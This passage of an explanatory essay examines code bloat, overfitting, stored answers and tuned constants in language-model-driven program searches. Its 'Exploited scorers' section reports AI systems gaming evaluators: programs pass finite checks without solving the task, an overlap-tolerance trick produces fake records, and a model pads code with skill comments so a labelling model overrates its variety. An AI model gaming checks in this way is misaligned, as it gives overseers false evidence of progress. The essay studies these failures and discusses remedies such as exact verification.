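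Another explanation is that far more long programs than short ones achieve any given score. Suppose 20 different lines have no effect wherever they appear. There are (15 choose 5) × 20⁵, or nearly ten billion, ways to add five such lines to a ten-line program, but only one version without them. A search that moves among programs of equal score will therefore mostly encounter padded ones. Coin-toss sampling offsets this because each additional bit halves a program's probability, but selection by score does not offset it.

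The padded programs all print the same object, so bloat makes a program's length a worse estimate of the object's complexity without making the object less regular.

Growth also depends on whether the search accepts changes that leave the score the same. If it accepts only improvements, useless code can enter a program only together with a useful change. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018) analyses a search that keeps one program and changes it at random, on two simple problems where each part of the program earns points largely by itself. Bloat was mild even without a preference for short programs, enlarging them by no more than a power of the logarithm of the problem size. With such a preference, the search removed useless parts whenever there were many of them and then easily improved the score.

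The protection argument applies less directly to systems like FunSearch, because their language models don't change lines at random. But a model may add long code anyway, a tendency that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call "complexity bias" in *LLM-Meta-SR*.

### Code length in language-model searches

Zhang and colleagues used a language model to evolve selection operators for symbolic regression. A selection operator is the code that decides which candidate formulas to combine into new ones. Each search lasted 20 generations with a population of 20 operators. To control length, the researchers asked the model for at most 30 lines. When choosing which operators survived, they also penalised any operator if a similar one scored at least as well and was at least as short.

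The table shows the median length and score of the best operators with and without these controls. The score is the average R² on four data sets, where 1 means perfect predictions. Some prompts also included advice about what makes a good selection operator.

| Model and prompt | Lines without control | Lines with control | Score without control | Score with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, with advice | 80 | 43 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
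| GPT-5 Mini, with advice | 124 | 50 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, no advice | 222 | 41 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no advice | 211 | 36 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

This is bloat in the strict sense, because the extra lines didn't raise the score. But the evidence is limited. Each figure comes from three runs, except the 222 lines, which come from the only run of its kind to finish within 24 hours. The searches without length control also used a different survival rule, so length control wasn't the only difference. The scores come from the same four data sets that guided the search, so they don't show whether the shorter operators work better on new data.

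Asking for 30 lines wasn't enough to keep operators that short, because language models don't always follow length instructions, so Zhang and colleagues added the survival rule. The Claude models similarly exceeded the three-feature limit in the experiments on detecting false claims.

Pelleriti and colleagues found less growth in their 121 runs of 100 rounds each. They compared the best program at the end of each run with the starting program. On mathematical problems, the median program ended with 1.33 times as many lines and 1.70 times as many numerical constants. On programming contest problems, where the starting programs were already large, the median program stayed about the same size. The growth on mathematical problems isn't necessarily bloat, because the scores rose too.

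The runs contained a lot of wasted editing. In the median run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted. Removing code sometimes helped. In one search, an edit that deleted the final optimisation phase and changed several constants raised the score by 0.067.

### Overfitting without growth

Bloat and overfitting can occur separately, although researchers have often linked them. Code that never affects the output can't fit accidental details of the test cases, and a short program can still depend on those details. *Model Selection and Overfitting in Genetic Programming* (2015) cites an earlier experiment in which overfitting occurred without any bloat.

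In a more recent example, the searches on the contest problems compared programs by their scores on public test cases. Pelleriti and colleagues later tested 30 combinations of run and problem on the private cases that the contest site AtCoder uses for judging. In nine of the 30, the public score improved but the private result got worse. Six of these losses were at most 200 rating points, and the other three were larger. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 private rating points while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

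So overfitting was common on problems where the median program hadn't grown. Some of the nine programs may have grown, since the length figure covers all the contest runs, not just those nine. But a rule that only stops growth would not have prevented the overfitting.

### Stored answers

In circle packing, a program that stores the answer can be shorter than one that computes it. The task is to place N circles in a unit square without overlaps so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A stored solution lists three numbers per circle, two for the centre and one for the radius. At about 12 characters per number, the list for 26 circles takes 940 characters. A solver of 50 ordinary lines would be longer, so a search that prefers shorter programs would favour the stored list on this one instance.

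A score on one instance doesn't discourage storing the answer either, because the list and the solver get the same score if they print the same packing. The search can also keep improving a stored packing by changing its digits. The list is useless for 27 circles, but that doesn't affect its score.

The comparison changes when a program has to solve several sizes. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, scored each solver on 12 sizes from 26 to 114, with 1,124 circles in all. Listing every circle would take about 40,000 characters, while the same solver can handle every size.

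However, Sander's system stored, outside the programs, the best packing that any solver had found for each size, so the final results could come from different programs. Counting the final program's characters therefore leaves out part of what produced the results, as it does with AlphaEvolve's search mode.

Evolved programs differ widely in how much of their text is data. One program in Pelleriti and colleagues' collection addresses the overlap problem described earlier, whose best known solutions are irregular step functions. Five of its 127 lines (about 4%) set numerical options, such as the number of steps (600) and the number of optimisation rounds (40,000). The program computes the 600 step heights. Listing them would take about 7,200 characters, while the program has about 5,100, assuming 40 characters per line. This difference is small, so length gives little reason to prefer computing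 this answer over storing it.

FunSearch's bin packing heuristic with 11 branches is nearly all data. It repeats one comparison ten times, and the rest is 21 numbers (ten thresholds and 11 return values). Scoring on many instances didn't discourage storing numbers this way, because the bin capacity and the range of item sizes never changed.

### Tuned constants

Changing numerical constants was the most common type of edit in Pelleriti and colleagues' runs. One example comes from the Heilbronn problem, the problem of placing points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The program used simulated annealing, a search method that accepts fewer bad moves as a "temperature" falls. One edit changed the cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, and within five rounds another edit restored the original line. The search then deleted and restored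 that line a second time.

To measure how much tuning alone could achieve, the researchers took 36 programs from the middle of runs and kept their structure fixed. A language model chose the constants to adjust, typically six per program, and an automatic tuner tried 24 settings. This improved 22 of the 36 programs. For 15 programs, the researchers also compared the tuned score with the best score at the end of the original run, and the tuned score was at least as good in 13 cases. In one Heilbronn search, evolution had reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, while the tuned program reached 0.886.

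Six constants with five digits each hold at most about 100 bits, far too few to store a large packing. But they can specify settings or a random seed that happen to work well on one instance. The resulting program looks like a general method and may have a sensible structure, but part of its score depends on those particular values.

Pelleriti and colleagues suggest publishing both the final score and the score that tuning can reach, so that readers can separate new structure from better constants. This distinction also matters for the FunSearch hypothesis, since if a later program beats an earlier one mainly because of its constants, its higher score is weak evidence that the search found a more regular object.

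### Exploited scorers

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve's programs exploited loopholes in the problem setup instead of solving the problem. Some loopholes arose when the evaluator used a finite number of checks to test a condition that must hold everywhere. For example, suppose a function must be non-negative for all x, but the evaluator checks only x = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function −|sin(100πx)| passes because it is zero at those points, although it is negative everywhere else. Other loopholes involved unreliable answers from cheap language models.

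An exploit can be much shorter than a real improvement. Suppose a circle packing evaluator allows overlaps of up to a millionth, to avoid rejecting valid packings because of rounding errors. The line `r+=5e-7` then increases every radius by half a millionth without failing the check. For 26 circles, this adds 0.000013 to the sum of the radii. Sander reports that his best results for 26 and 32 circles equalled the existing records or came within a millionth of them, so with such an evaluator, this line could have produced an apparent record. A real improvement would need a better arrangement and perhaps many more lines of search code, so a preference for short programs would favour the exploit.

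The same exploit works for every number of circles, and its benefit grows with that number, reaching 0.000057 for 114 circles. Scoring on many sizes wouldn't expose it, and neither would testing on new sizes with the same evaluator. The Occam bound doesn't help, because it limits errors as measured by the evaluator. A short exploit that scores well on many random examples will probably score well on new ones too.

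Some exploits make programs longer. *AI Finds A Way* describes ACES, a system that asks a language model to generate varied programming puzzles. A second model labelled each puzzle with the skills it required. The first model began adding long comments to its code that listed skills such as tree traversal, even when the code was a simple script unrelated to them. The second model included these skills in its labels, so the collection appeared far more varied than it was. The researchers fixed this by removing the comments before labelling.

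The comments made the programs longer, but they were easier to produce than code that used those skills. A search may therefore find a long exploit early if the language model is likely to write it.

### Remedies and what they cost

A length penalty has to set how many points to subtract per character. Minimum description length measures both the model and its errors in bits, so it can add them directly, but there is no natural conversion between characters and vectors in a cap set. If the penalty per character is too high, the search can get stuck at a short, mediocre program. In eight dimensions, FunSearch's starting function gives 256 vectors, and the evolved function of about 600 characters gives 512. At half a point per character, the evolved function would lose about 300 points and score about 212, which is less than the starting function's penalized score. A lower penalty can still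 block progress. At a tenth of a point per character, a change that adds 100 characters has to gain more than ten vectors immediately to raise the score, even if it would lead to much larger gains later.

FunSearch's sampling rule avoids this problem by comparing lengths only when scores are equal. But in circle packing, where a score can have 15 digits, different programs may almost never tie. Some genetic programming systems therefore group programs with similar scores and prefer the shortest in each group. Naik and Dabhi (*Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming*, 2013) tested two such methods and two other kinds of length control on six problems, and found that the best method depended on the problem.

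Scoring on many instances discourages stored answers, but it takes more computing time. Sander allowed each solver 120 seconds per size and ran six sizes at a time, so one evaluation could take four minutes. Georgiev and colleagues also got significantly better results when a single experiment covered related instances, such as geometric problems with different numbers of points and dimensions. According to *Model Selection and Overfitting in Genetic Programming*, earlier studies reduced both running time and overfitting by scoring each generation on a random subset of the data.

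Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, compared the use of 50 and 200 training examples on 25 programming tasks. They counted a program as correct only if it passed all its training examples and 2,000 further tests. PushGP, a genetic programming system, solved fewer tasks with 50 examples, as did OpenAI's GPT-4o when the prompt contained only examples. When the prompt also described the task in words, having fewer examples made no such difference. A description can therefore replace many examples, but the user must already know what the program should do, which isn't the case for a new mathematical construction.

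A held-out test set needs examples that the search never uses, and it becomes less reliable each time someone uses it to choose between programs. If a program makes no errors on 100 new examples, the upper bound on its error rate is 7.6% when we choose it from 100 finished programs, up from the earlier 4.6% for five. Running the test during the search and feeding the results back to the model would turn the held-out examples into training examples.

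Exact verification, where possible, is the best protection against exploited scorers. Sander used a separate checker that shared no code with the solvers, allowed no overlap between circles, recalculated the sum of the radii, and shrank the circles slightly to allow for rounding. For step functions in the overlap problem, a finite check can be complete. If a function has 600 steps of equal width, it is non-negative everywhere if all 600 heights are. Its overlap with a shifted mirror image changes linearly between multiples of the step width, so the largest overlap must occur at one of 1,199 shifts, and a program cannot exploit the gaps between them.

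An encoding can also make invalid outputs impossible. In their hypercube searches with FunSearch, Ellenberg and colleagues represented an ordering of n objects as a list of whole numbers from 1 to n − 1, where each number i means "swap neighbours i and i + 1". Every such list produces a valid ordering, so they did not need to penalise outputs that repeat or omit an object.

Strict checks can make a search harder because a program that nearly works gets no credit. A search can avoid this by using a smooth score for guidance and an exact check before accepting a result. This takes more work to set up and is only possible if the user can state exactly what counts as valid.

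Even an exact check of a result doesn't show what produced the improvement. Packomania, a website that collects the best known packings, accepted ten records from Sander's system for sizes between 101 and 114. But the starting solver had already beaten all ten previous records before the language model proposed its first change. The 14 rounds that followed raised the total score over the 12 sizes from 59.39 to 59.98, about 1%. Nearly all of that gain came in the first five rounds, which cost $4.96. The other nine cost $22.76 and added 0.02.
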